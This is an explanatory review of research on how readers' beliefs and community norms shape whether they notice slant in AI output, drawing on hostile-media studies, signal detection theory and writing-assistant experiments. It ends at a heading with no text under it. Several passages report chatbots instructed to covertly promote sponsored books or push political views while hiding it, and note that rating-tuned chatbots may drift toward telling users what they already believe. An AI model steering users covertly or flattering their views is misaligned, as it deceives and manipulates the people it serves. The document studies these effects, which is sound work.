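# How readers' beliefs and community norms decide whether slanted AI output is noticed

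## What it means for slant to go unnoticed

Slant is a systematic tilt towards one side of a contested question, through what an AI system's answer states, stresses or leaves out. People who read the same slanted text often disagree about whether it is slanted. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) gave people a writing assistant that argued one side of a debate. Of the users who agreed with the assistant, 10% called its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. The assistant had the same instructions for both groups, so most of that gap presumably comes from the readers.

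Some slant is obvious. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) cite this episode in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* and point out that a company could slant its chatbot less obviously, by having it stress some sources and arguments over others, and users might never notice. Readers who don't notice the slant have no particular reason to discount what they read or check it.

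What readers already believe and what their community treats as normal both affect whether they recognise slant in AI output. Researchers have far more evidence on readers' beliefs than on community norms.

### Slant, notice and influence

Slant is a property of the text, so judging it requires a standard that doesn't depend on the reader being studied. Experimenters usually build the slant in and then check it. Jakesch and colleagues instructed a language model to argue that social media is good (or bad) for society, then had outside raters label a sample of its suggestions. The raters judged that 86% of the full sentences supported the intended side and 8% were balanced. When the model only finished a sentence the user had begun, 62% of its suggestions supported the intended side.

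Notice is a reader's report that an output was slanted or trying to persuade, whether or not the output changed the reader's mind. How a researcher asks for the report matters. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias*, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to rate how biased short news-like statements seemed and, separately, to mark the biased words, which is harder to fake. Political agreement with a statement was the strongest predictor of doing poorly at finding its biased words.

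Influence is a change the text causes in what the reader thinks or does. Researchers often report attitude shifts in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely people's answers spread. A shift of 0.2 SD would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 58th percentile. In the writing-assistant experiment, attitudes shifted by about 0.2 SD in whichever direction the assistant argued.

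A study can count the people who noticed the slant by asking them, but it cannot count the people who changed their minds because of the text, since nobody can observe what a particular person would have thought without reading it. Experimenters can measure influence only as a difference between randomly assigned groups.

### Four combinations

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes a shopping experiment in which a chatbot's slant influenced people's choices but few noticed it, while a search page's slant had little clear influence and was rarely noticed. Participants chose an e-book from a large catalogue in which the researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a chatbot was told to promote those books and hide that it was doing so, 40.7% of people picked one, about twice the 20% expected by chance,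 and only 14.6% reported any bias. Other participants used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books at the top. They picked one 22.4% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, and scored 2.9% on a measure of correctly naming the promoted books.

People can also see the push plainly and move anyway. Velez and colleagues had some participants hold a single openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Those participants rated the chatbot 1.55 SD more "trying to persuade" than participants who chatted about autumn, and their attitudes still moved by 0.36 SD. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, recorded notice and choice in the same people, using a shopping assistant built on GPT-4.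 About 61% noticed that it was steering them and 39% did not, and the steering shifted choices in both groups, somewhat more among those who had missed it. (The comparison between the groups is a loose one. People sorted themselves into noticers and non-noticers after the steering had begun, so they may differ in other ways.)

People can notice slant without being influenced by it. A voter, for example, may read the other party's leaflet, know what it is for, and vote as planned. Experiments have only partly shown this. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), a chatbot moved attitudes by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when people received no disclosure, and by 6.3 points when a notice told them it was meant to persuade them and how. The notice also made them more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy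 intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found a similar reduction, 48.1%, from warnings that chatbots can be instructed to persuade. These averages don't show whether, for example, everyone moved half as far or half the people stopped moving altogether.

People who are more sceptical of a chatbot are not necessarily protected from its influence either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or validate its user. They warned people that a chatbot might take their side even when they were wrong. People then rated the chatbot slightly less objective (by 0.11 SD), but the warning had no detectable effect on how convinced they were afterwards that they had been in the right in a personal quarrel.

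### Hits, false alarms, sensitivity and criterion

The share of readers who call a slanted text slanted is evidence of detection only if it exceeds the share who call a balanced text slanted. If 30% of the same readers say so in each case, they haven't shown that they can tell the two apart. Jakesch and colleagues gave nobody a balanced assistant, so their 10% and 30% figures have no such baseline.

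Signal detection theory deals with this problem. Radar researchers did much of the early work, and psychologists took it up in the 1950s. The method requires trials with the signal and trials without it. A "yes" is a hit if the signal is present and a false alarm if it is absent, while a "no" is a miss in the first case and a correct rejection in the second. For slant, a hit is a report of slant in a text that has it, and a false alarm is a report of slant or persuasion in a text where nobody introduced any.

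The theory assumes that every trial leaves an impression of some strength and that the strength varies at random, so that even an empty trial sometimes feels like something. Impressions from empty trials form one bell curve. Impressions from signal trials form a second curve, further along and usually overlapping the first. The observer picks a cut-off, the criterion, and says "yes" to anything above it. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in SDs. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

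d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve (z of 50% is 0, z of 84% is about 1). The number c locates the criterion. It is zero when the observer has no leaning either way, positive when the observer is slow to say "yes", and negative when the observer is quick to.

Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, kept people busy with a visual task, showed some of them an unexpected object, and asked everyone whether they had noticed anything unusual. Of those shown the object, 71% said yes, as did 7.2% of those who weren't shown it. The formulas give a d′ of about 2.0 and a c of 0.45, so people were good at telling whether the object was there but reluctant to report it. They might hold back because, for example, they doubt that what they saw counted as unusual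 or don't want to admit that their attention wandered from the task.

Such people may have registered something even when they answer "no". In another of these experiments, 28.6% of participants said they hadn't noticed a red line, but 63.6% of that group then correctly picked which side it had been on, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A reader who ticks "balanced" may likewise have registered more than that answer shows, though the result may not carry over from red lines to arguments.

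The criterion can also be set so that people readily say yes. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 97.8% of the people who saw a label reading "AI-generated" remembered it afterwards, but 29.5% of those who saw no label also said they remembered one. Treated as hit and false-alarm rates, those figures give a d′ of about 2.6 and a c of about −0.7. The tendency to say yes plausibly arose because nearly all the participants knew they were talking to an AI, so a label seemed likely. A false-alarm rate near 30% is therefore realistic for a question asked after a chat with an AI.

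Research on misinformation already separates the two quantities for a related question, whether people accept a claim as true. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (2025), Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues distinguish the ability to tell true from false, the general readiness to accept claims, and "myside bias", which they treat as a lower threshold for accepting claims that suit one's own views. Politics seems to affect mostly how readily people accept claims, and to have less effect on how well they tell true from false. In *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, political agreement had an effect of about 0.66 on people's readiness to say "true" and only about 0.08 on their ability to tell true statements from false ones. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports the same pattern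 for news headlines, where agreement clearly affected bias but had no credible effect on discrimination. A text can be slanted even if every sentence in it is true, so believing a claim isn't the same as failing to notice slant. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that readers who rarely notice slant lack the skill to detect it.

### A reader with a reference point

Unlike a red line, which is either there or not, slant runs in two directions from a middle, and readers disagree about where the middle is. A small model can represent this, though it is an illustration and nobody has fitted it to data.

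Put texts on a scale where s = 0 is balanced, positive numbers favour one side and negative numbers the other. Each reader has a reference point m, the position that the reader treats as neutral. Each reader also has a criterion k, which is how large a departure from the reference point must seem before the reader calls it slant. Impressions carry random noise with an SD of 1. The reader reports slant when

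|s − m + noise| > k.

In this example, k is 1.5 and a text is slanted towards the positive side, at s = +1. For a reader whose reference point m is also +1, the slant is congenial, meaning that it favours the side the reader is already on. The gap s − m is zero, so the reader reports slant only if noise exceeds 1.5 in either direction, which happens about 13% of the time. For a reader at m = −1, the slant is uncongenial and the gap is 2. This is already past the criterion, so the reader reports slant unless noise reduces the impression by more than 0.5. About 69% of such readers notice the slant.

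When both groups read a balanced text, which lies one unit from each reader's reference point, about 31% of each group call it slanted. Nearly all of those who do say it favours the other side, a pattern psychologists call the hostile media effect.

| Text | Reader's reference point | Report slant at k = 1.5 | Report slant at k = 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s = +1 | m = +1 | 13% | 32% |
| s = +1 | m = −1 | 69% | 84% |
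| s = 0 | m = +1 or −1 | 31% | 52% |

Readers at +1 complain more about the balanced text (31%) than about the text that really is slanted their way (13%). Those figures give a d′ of about −0.6, as if these readers were worse than chance at detecting slant. For readers at −1, d′ is about +1.0. Yet both groups have the same noise in the model. The difference comes entirely from where each group puts the middle, and a researcher who computed d′ without asking readers which way a text leaned could easily mistake it for a difference in skill.

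The notice threshold is the amount of slant at which half of an audience reports it. For positive slant, this threshold is about 2.5 for readers at +1 and about 0.5 for readers at −1. Most readers at −1 would therefore report a text at s = 1.5, but most readers at +1 would not.

Lowering the criterion to 1.0 makes everyone readier to report slant. Now 32% of readers at +1 and 84% of readers at −1 notice the slanted text, both higher than before. False alarms also rise, with about 52% of each group calling the balanced text slanted. Readers are no better at telling the texts apart (for readers at −1, d′ goes from 0.98 to 0.95). This is the worry about any campaign that simply tells people to be on their guard, because the number of people who "spot the bias" will go up even if they have learned nothing about where the bias is.

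The model has only one dimension, treats all readers in a group as alike, and leaves out influence. It also assumes that readers sense slant by omission as easily as slant by loaded wording, which surely overstates their ability to sense omissions.

### Two ways for a norm to act

What a community treats as normal can move the reference point in this model, because people learn from those around them what counts as the middle. If everyone a reader talks to sits at +1, a text at +1 may sound like common sense.

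It can also move the criterion, k, through shared expectations about how far a given kind of source will try to persuade. People expect persuasion from an advertisement but not from a reference book. Such expectations could raise k if a community takes salesmanship by chatbots for granted and doesn't think it worth reporting, or lower k if the community has learned to distrust chatbots and may report even a slight slant. One of Salvi and colleagues' results might be an example of a raised k. They told some shoppers that the chatbot would promote certain books and labeled each one "Sponsored", but the score for naming the promoted books still reached only 35.1%. The researchers suspect that people noticed the labels but didn't count sponsorship as bias.

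The two routes are hard to tell apart from a single slanted text. For example, if readers start with a reference point of m = 0 and a criterion of k = 1.5, a norm could either move m to +1 or raise k to 2.0.

| Readers | Text at −1 | Text at 0 | Text at +1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point (m = 0, k = 1.5) | 31% | 13% | 31% |
| Reference point moved (m = +1, k = 1.5) | 69% | 31% | 13% |
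| Criterion raised (m = 0, k = 2.0) | 16% | 5% | 16% |

The rate at which readers notice the text at +1 drops from 31% to 13% by one route and to 16% by the other, and few experiments could detect that three-point difference. The routes are easy to tell apart in the other two columns. A moved reference point makes readers *more* likely to object to the balanced text and to the text on the other side, while a raised criterion makes them less likely to object to any of the texts. An experiment meant to distinguish the routes therefore has to include balanced texts and texts that lean each way.

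Even that works only because readers in the model apply the same criterion in both directions. If readers need more evidence to object to slant toward their own side than toward the other, their answers can look exactly as they would if their reference point had moved. In vision science, *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* explains that a shift in people's responses can come from a change in what they perceive or in where they draw the line, and that behaviour cannot distinguish the two without some direct measure of the internal state. Similarly, partisans who don't object to a friendly text may experience it as neutral, or they may notice the slant and let it pass.

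A reader's own opinion can also move the reference point, which makes it hard to find evidence about the effect of norms. Most people live among others who broadly agree with them, so opinion and community usually move m in the same direction. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they thought of social media, but not what the people around them considered a middling view of it. Separating the two effects requires readers who differ from their community, such as someone who holds +1 where the community's middle is −1. With k at 1.5, such a reader will notice a text at +1 about 13% of the time if their own opinion sets the reference point, and about 69% of the time if the community sets it.

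## How partisans judge slanted and neutral news

The best-known evidence that people disagree about slant comes from research on the hostile media effect, in which opposing camps each see the same coverage as biased against them. *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) tested this with television reports on a massacre in Beirut.

### The Beirut coverage

In September 1982, Lebanese militiamen killed civilians in the refugee camps of Sabra and Shatila, shortly after Israeli forces had moved into West Beirut. Much of the American coverage was about how responsible Israel was. Vallone and colleagues showed 144 Stanford students six segments from the main networks, 36 minutes in all. Of the students, 68 called themselves generally pro-Israeli, 27 generally pro-Arab, and 49 mixed or neutral. The partisans already disagreed about the events. On average, pro-Israeli students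 gave Israel 22% of the responsibility for the massacre, and pro-Arab students gave it 57%.

Students from different camps usually watched the same tape together, but their answers afterwards suggest that they saw it very differently.

| Question | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
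| Editors' own views (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would turn more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

On every question, the neutral students' answers were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students. Feldman's chapter on the effect in *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication* says the neutral viewers found the coverage "relatively balanced", which somewhat overstates their view, since they rated it 3.8 on a scale where 5 was fair. But Vallone and colleagues warn against concluding that the pro-Israeli students were right. American opinion generally favoured Israel at the time, so students who thought of themselves as neutral may not have been in the middle. Also, only the neutral students who knew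 little about the conflict shared the pro-Israeli view of the coverage. Those who knew as much as a typical partisan gave ratings about midway between the two camps. Nobody scored the tapes against an outside standard, so the experiment shows that the camps disagreed but not which of them, if either, was right.

In both camps, students who rated their own knowledge higher saw more bias against their side (correlations of 0.31 for pro-Israeli students and 0.41 for pro-Arab students). This may be partly because people who know more can think of more that the programme left out. But students who rated their knowledge higher also tended to care more (a correlation of 0.74), so the experiment can't clearly separate the effects of knowledge and passion.

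### Did they see different programmes, or want different ones?

A viewer who calls a programme biased is comparing it with their idea of a fair one. The pro-Arab students might have complained because the programme seemed friendly to Israel, or because they thought a fair programme would have been much harsher on Israel. In the previous section's reference-point model, the first explanation is a change in how the viewer perceives s, and the second is a change in m. Only the gap between s and m affects the viewer's answer, so one cannot tell from a single rating of overall bias which explanation is right.

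Vallone and colleagues argued that both were going on. As evidence that perceptions differed, they pointed to the counts of favourable and unfavourable references and, especially, to the forecasts about neutral viewers. Each side expected the programmes to turn neutral viewers against it, even though partisans would presumably like to believe that an undecided person who saw the evidence would agree with them.

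As evidence that the two camps applied different standards, the researchers compared them again while statistically controlling for what each student thought the programmes had contained, and a large difference in perceived bias remained. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because a few questions measure students' perceptions only roughly, and controlling for a rough measure removes only part of the influence of those perceptions. Some difference would probably have remained even if both camps had applied the same standards.

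### How large and how reliable the effect is

The effect doesn't always appear. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, the same researchers telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66% said the media had generally been fair. Among those who saw bias, 89% thought it was against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers tried several times to reproduce this with specific newspaper and magazine articles, but found no general tendency to see hostile bias. They suspected that few of their participants still cared, so they switched to coverage of the Middle East, a subject on which they could find people with strong and lasting feelings.

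Hansen and Kim (2011), in *Is the Media Biased Against Me?*, pooled 34 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.30 between people's side and how they judged the coverage, which is roughly a 0.6 SD difference between camps. Krismer (2020), in *The Hostile Media Effect*, a preregistered meta-analysis done as a master's thesis, criticises their statistics and their mixing of different kinds of study. Some of the 34 studies asked people about the press in general, so nobody knows what coverage each person had in mind. Krismer kept only studies that gave both camps the same text or programme and asked which way it leaned. Across 46 comparisons from 23 such studies, the average difference was 0.67 SD (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.93). At that size, the average member of one camp sees more bias in a given direction than about 75% of the other camp does.

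Both analyses therefore give about the same answer, which is reassuring because they share only 12 studies. However, about 80% of the variation in Krismer's data lies between studies, and individual results run from about −0.5 SD (a gap in the opposite direction) to 2.24 SD in the Beirut experiment. Later studies also tend to find smaller effects. Anyone planning an evaluation of AI output should expect a much smaller effect than the Stanford result, particularly on subjects that people don't feel strongly about.

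### The same words as news and as a student essay

Gunther and Schmitt (2004), in *Mapping Boundaries of the Hostile Media Effect*, gave people the same text about genetically modified food, but told some that it came from a national newspaper and others that it was a college student's essay. According to the UW-Madison College of Agricultural and Life Sciences' *Hostile media or fair and balanced reporting?*, the readers included biotechnology researchers who favoured such food and members of a food cooperative that opposed it, and neutral readers found the article fair.

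Both camps found the text hostile to their side when it was presented as a newspaper article, but not when it was presented as an essay. On some measures, each camp thought the essay favoured its own side. Krismer calculates a partisan gap of 0.81 SD for one version, presumably the newspaper article, and 0.12 SD for the other, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Gunther and Schmitt attribute the difference to reach. In their account, when a text goes out to the public, partisans think about its effect on other people and become alert to anything that might mislead those people. When hardly anyone else will read it, they judge it against their own opinion and find the parts that support them. But readers may simply hold a newspaper article to a stricter standard than a student essay, because newspapers promise neutrality and student essays usually don't. A later experiment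 described in Feldman's chapter helps a little to separate these explanations, because it compared two newspapers, both supposed to be neutral. People judged an article less favourably when it came from a national newspaper than from a regional one. In Krismer's pooled comparison, effects were also smaller for texts with a small audience (by 0.41 SD), but the difference was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

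It isn't clear whether an AI answer is more like an essay or a newspaper article. Each reply is written for one person, but the same system answers millions of others. If people treat the reply as private, the essay result suggests that they will tend to see a mixed answer as supporting their side. They may then complain less about slant in an AI answer than they would if the same words appeared in a newspaper.

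### When the news really is slanted

The experiments described so far used coverage meant to be balanced. In 2001, Gunther, Christen, Liebhart and Chia introduced the *relative* hostile media effect, which applies to coverage that does lean one way. Both camps may agree on the direction of the slant but disagree on how much there is, with the camp that the coverage opposes seeing more. The 2001 study used coverage of research on primates. Krismer puts the two differences between camps at 0.89 and 1.35 standard deviations.

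In *Partisan Differences in Opinionated News Perceptions* (2011), Feldman ran three online experiments comparing opinionated cable-style news with ordinary news. People generally saw more bias in the opinionated version. But people who agreed with the opinion saw less bias than people with no strong view, and much less than people who disagreed. Feldman calls this a "bias against bias".

Supporters saw less slant than opponents did, but that difference alone could mean that the opponents were exaggerating. Supporters also saw less slant than viewers with no strong view, which is better evidence that agreement made them miss something, although the Beirut experiment suggests that uncommitted viewers aren't perfect judges. Jakesch and colleagues found a similar gap between users who agreed and disagreed with their writing assistant, but they had no uncommitted group for comparison.

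Partisans in Feldman's experiments differed more in how biased they found the host than in how biased they found the story. In a later chapter, she suggests that blatant slant in a story may leave less room for disagreement, while judging a presenter's bias is more personal. Krismer's analysis includes only one comparison from Feldman's experiments, with a difference of 0.02 SD (interval −0.46 to 0.50), so the size of the effect depends a good deal on which question is asked and who answers it.

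Most of these experiments also assigned people something to read or watch. In one experiment described in Feldman's chapter, opposing camps each thought a balanced article was biased against them when it was assigned, but their judgments did not differ significantly when they had chosen it themselves. In another, letting people switch away from opinionated cable news weakened the effect but did not remove it. People who choose their source may therefore be less critical of it than laboratory results suggest.

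### Fox, CNN and the decision to share

Readers also judge a text by who published it. Lo Iacono and Daniel Dores Cruz (2022), in *Hostile media perception affects news bias, but not news sharing intentions*, ran two preregistered experiments with 817 and 819 Americans. They first measured participants' politics and opinions of Fox News and CNN. Two to three weeks later, each participant read a short, neutrally written report of a real event, labeled as coming from one of the two outlets. The reports in one experiment described a police officer killing or saving a civilian, and those in the other described citizens obeying social distancing rules or protesting against them. Participants then rated the report on eight qualities, such as "fair" and "accurate", which the researchers combined into a bias score from 0 to 4.

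The more conservative the reader, the more biased a report seemed under the CNN label compared with the identical report under the Fox label. Each step along a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative added 0.15 points to that difference for the report on the police killing, 0.23 for the one on the protests and 0.20 for the one on people obeying the rules. Over the whole scale, that adds up to about 0.9 to 1.4 points, a large change on a scale of 0 to 4. For the report on the officer who saved a life, the estimate was 0.05 and not significant, perhaps because few people find such a story controversial.

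The researchers also asked people how willing they were to share the report on social media, on a scale from 0 to 3. The label seemed to matter much less for sharing. Only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant, and barely, so the researchers concluded that perceiving bias has little effect on sharing.

The effect on willingness to share is small, but calling it zero would be too strong. All four estimates point in the predicted direction, with conservatives less willing to share from CNN, relative to Fox, than liberals were. A rough average of the four is −0.06 per step, with a standard error of about 0.024, which is unlikely to be chance if the estimates are independent. Over the whole scale, that amounts to about a third of a point out of three. These are also stated intentions, and actual sharing might respond differently. Still, readers who call a report biased evidently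 don't reject it entirely, so the number of people who object to a text is a poor guide to what they will do with it.

### Explanations, and what would separate them

Feldman's chapter gives three main explanations for why partisans see hostility in balanced news. The first is selective recall, in which partisans remember the parts that hurt their side better than the parts that help it. The second is selective categorisation, in which both sides remember the same parts but classify them differently, so a sentence that one side finds neutral seems like an attack to the other. The third is different standards, in which both sides agree on what the text contains but disagree about what a fair text would contain.

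Researchers can test for these three causes more directly than Vallone and colleagues did. If the cause is memory, the effect should shrink when people can see the text while they judge it, and a recognition test should show that they remember hostile sentences better. If the cause is categorisation, opposing readers who label the text sentence by sentence should disagree about the labels. If the cause is different standards, their labels should match, but readers asked to edit the text until it is fair should produce different versions. Feldman reports that early studies supported different standards, but more stringent later tests favoured categorisation.

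If two camps disagree only about standards, an evaluator measuring slant in AI output could ask both to mark which sentences favour which side and get the same answer from each. If they categorise sentences differently, even this apparently factual task will depend on who does it.

Categorisation fits an older theory of assimilation and contrast. Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland proposed in 1961 that people have a range of positions they accept and a range they reject. Views in the accepted range seem closer to their own than they are (assimilation), and views in the rejected range seem further away (contrast). Strongly committed people reject more positions, so they may reject even a moderate text. If two camps differed only in their reference points, the gap between their ratings should be the same for every text. Under assimilation and contrast, the gap should be larger for a text at one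 camp's own position than for a balanced text, because that camp would assimilate it and the other would contrast it. Testing this would require a series of texts with carefully spaced amounts of slant. Krismer's comparison can't settle the question because it sorts results by whether the two camps' average answers fell on the same side of the scale, not by how slanted the text was.

None of these explanations accounts well for the student essay, because readers presumably had the same memory and opinions in both conditions. A defender of categorisation could say that a large audience makes people reject more positions, and Feldman's chapter suggests something similar. This is plausible, but much of the explanation would then depend on the size of the audience.

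### A reader who updates rationally

The explanations so far all involve an error or a motive, but Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) that readers can disagree about a source's quality without either. A reader who is unsure how good a source is should think better of it when its reports match what the reader already had reason to expect.

A small example shows the result. Either policy A or policy B works better. A good source always reports the truth, and a poor one decides what to report by flipping a coin. The reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the source is good and is 80% sure that A works better.

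If the source reports "A", there are two ways this could have happened. The source could be good and A could be true, which has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Or the source could be poor and the coin came up A, with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. So

P(good | "A") = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.25) ≈ 62%.

If it reports "B", a good source would have done so only if B is true, with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, while a poor one would again have done so with probability 0.25:

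P(good | "B") = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.25) ≈ 29%.

A reader who starts out 80% sure of B gets these figures in reverse. Both readers apply the same rule to the same report, but one ends up with 62% confidence in the source and the other with 29%.

The report also changes what they think about the policies.

| Belief in A before reading | Report | Confidence that the source is good | Belief in A afterwards |
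| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | "A" | 62% | 92% |
| 80% | "B" | 29% | 57% |
| 20% | "A" | 29% | 43% |
| 20% | "B" | 62% | 8% |

In the second row, the reader loses confidence in the source, and would probably say so in a survey, yet the report still moves them from 80% to 57%. In the first row, the reader thinks better of the source and becomes surer of what they already believed. So even a perfectly rational reader can be influenced by a source they distrust, and a reader can be influenced by a source that agrees with them without having any complaint about it.

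In this kind of model, a balanced source can lose the confidence of partisans on both sides. This extends Gentzkow and Shapiro's argument. Suppose a source reports on ten separate questions, and a partisan thinks there is an 80% chance on each that the truth favours their side. The source then reports five findings for each side. If the partisan is right, a good source would produce an even split only about 2.6% of the time, while a source that reports at random, as if flipping a coin, would do so about 24.6% of the time. A partisan who was 50% confident that the source was good is now about 10% confident. The same calculation applies to a partisan on the other side, while someone who expected an even split stays at 50%.

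This closely resembles the hostile media effect, except that these readers conclude that the source is incompetent, whereas the Stanford students thought the editors were on the other side. If we added a third type of source that deliberately favours the opponent, an even split might well count as evidence of hostility. Even then, it is hard to see why the same report on GM food should seem hostile from a newspaper and friendly from a student. A student may be a less reliable source, but that gives a rational reader no reason to see the text as leaning the other way.

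The clearest test would separate what people expect from what they want. A rational reader distrusts surprising reports, welcome or not, while a motivated reader distrusts unwelcome reports, even expected ones. Perryman, Foley and Wagner (2020), in *Is Bad News Biased?*, showed 863 people election stories that reported polls, and partisans saw more bias when their own candidate was behind. They may have seen bias because the news was unwelcome, or because they expected their candidate to be ahead. Asking people beforehand who they thought was leading would help distinguish these explanations, since on Gentzkow and Shapiro's account a supporter who expected bad news should find it believable. Lo Iacono and Daniel Dores Cruz attribute their results to political motivation because the label effect survived controls for what people already thought of the outlets. That is some evidence for motivation,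 but a general rating of an outlet may not capture what a reader expects from it on a particular subject.

Gentzkow and Shapiro were mainly interested in how this affects sources. In the example, the reader who favours A ends up with an average of about 45% confidence in a poor source that flips a coin. That rises to 62% if the source reports "A" every time and the reader doesn't suspect this. A source that wants a good reputation therefore has a reason to tell customers what they already believe. The incentive weakens if customers find out the truth some other way, because they can then see that the source reported "A" when B was true. A chatbot tuned on users' ratings could be under similar pressure, especially on questions where users never learn the right answer.

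### Opinions and the people around the reader

People get many of their expectations about the media from other people, so group norms could affect how they judge the news. We can learn little about this from the experiments above. For example, the Beirut researchers recruited some of their partisans through pro-Arab and pro-Israeli student associations, whose members differed in their social circles as well as their opinions.

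*The Impact of Individual and Interpersonal Factors on Perceived News Media Bias* (Eveland and Shah, 2003) used a national survey to examine whether conversations with like-minded people reinforce Republicans' belief that the media have a liberal bias. Feldman's chapter reports that both these conversations and conservative leaders' complaints seem to reinforce it. But a survey of this kind can't show whether the conversations or the belief came first, because people who distrust the press may look for friends who distrust it too. The survey also measured opinions about the media as a whole, which might affect a reader's judgement of a particular article by moving the reference point, lowering the criterion, or both.

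Feldman's chapter also describes a 2009 study by Gunther, Miller and Liebhart in which people who identified more strongly with their group viewed the coverage less favourably, while people with more extreme attitudes viewed it more favourably. This suggests that group and opinion can influence judgments in opposite directions. Group identification isn't the same as a norm about what counts as neutral, but a researcher who records only people's opinions and uses them to represent their community too could miss an effect or even get its direction wrong.

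### News with a machine's byline

The Stanford students attributed political views to the editors. If readers see bias because they suspect the author, telling them that a machine wrote the text should reduce the bias they see, at least among those who think machines are impartial. If they are mostly comparing the text with their own idea of the political middle, the byline should make little difference.

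Chenyan Jia and Ruibo Liu (2021), in *Algorithmic or Human Source?*, tested this with 511 people. They used a language model to generate comparable headlines that were favourable to Donald Trump, neutral or unfavourable, and credited them to a human, an algorithm, or an algorithm with human help. The relative hostile media effect appeared with all three bylines, so partisans disagreed about how slanted a headline was even when they believed that no human had written it. People found headlines credited to a human alone more believable than those credited to an algorithm, with or without human help. The byline did affect the gap between partisans for anti-Trump headlines, so the reader's politics and the supposed author may interact on some subjects. Reading a headline under a byline also involves much less interaction than asking a chatbot a question, and people may trust a machine more, or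 less, when they have been talking to it.

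## Writing with an opinionated AI assistant

People using a writing assistant judge suggestions for their own text rather than someone else's writing, as in the news experiments. Earlier studies found that slanted suggestions can change what people write in film and restaurant reviews. Jakesch and colleagues ran the first large experiment on whether such suggestions also change people's opinions on a public issue.

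### The social media experiment

The 1,506 participants, all in the United States, saw a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society and wrote a reply of at least five sentences. About a third wrote without help. The others had an assistant built on GPT-3, which the researchers had set to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. About a second and a half after a writer paused, the assistant suggested a continuation, which the writer could accept word by word with the tab key.

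The researchers slanted the model with only two hidden instructions. The first came before the writer's text and told the model which side to explain. With that instruction alone, the model tended to go along with writers who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers repeated it just before the writer's latest sentence.

Independent judges then labelled each sentence of the replies. Writers with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. These figures are probably odds ratios, since they come from a logistic regression. If so, the share of favourable sentences rose from 28% without an assistant to about 44% with the favourable one, which is a large increase but less than a doubling.

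Convenience explains some of this shift. On a scale from −1 to 1, people who finished in under 160 seconds moved 0.38 towards the assistant's side, compared with 0.20 for people who took four to six minutes. But the slower writers still moved, and people overall wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions. They took only 11.5% of their sentences whole from the assistant, and about one in four people accepted no suggestions.

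The assistants shifted participants' opinions less than their text. Opinions shifted by 0.22 SD with the favourable assistant and 0.19 SD with the critical one, while the text shifted by about 0.5 SD. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answer the researchers seemed to want.

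Jakesch and colleagues call this *latent persuasion*. Unlike an advertiser, who writes a message to convince someone, a language model may make some views easier to express than others. This can happen by accident and without the user or developer knowing.

### Less notice, but more reported influence

Among users who agreed with the assistant, 10% called its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. Yet users who agreed were more likely to say the assistant had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument (34%, compared with about 20% of those who disagreed).

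Users who agreed with the assistant accepted more of its suggestions, so they had more help to report. "Inspired" also sounds positive, so someone who already dislikes social media and picks up a point about cyberbullying from the assistant can truthfully say that it inspired them, without thinking it one-sided. Someone who disagrees with the assistant will reject more suggestions and may take each rejection as proof of independence.

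Interviews support this explanation. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written with a similar assistant, replaying each session so that they could say what they had been thinking at each point. One person denied being influenced, pointing out that they had rejected some of the suggestions. Two people who disagreed with the assistant said that its suggestions made them want to argue back, so it still influenced what they wrote about. The 20% figure therefore probably understates how much the assistant affected people who disagreed with it.

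An evaluator can't judge whether users noticed slant by asking whether the assistant influenced them. In this experiment, that would have made the users who agreed with the assistant look more alert to slant than the others.

### How far to trust the 10% and the 30%

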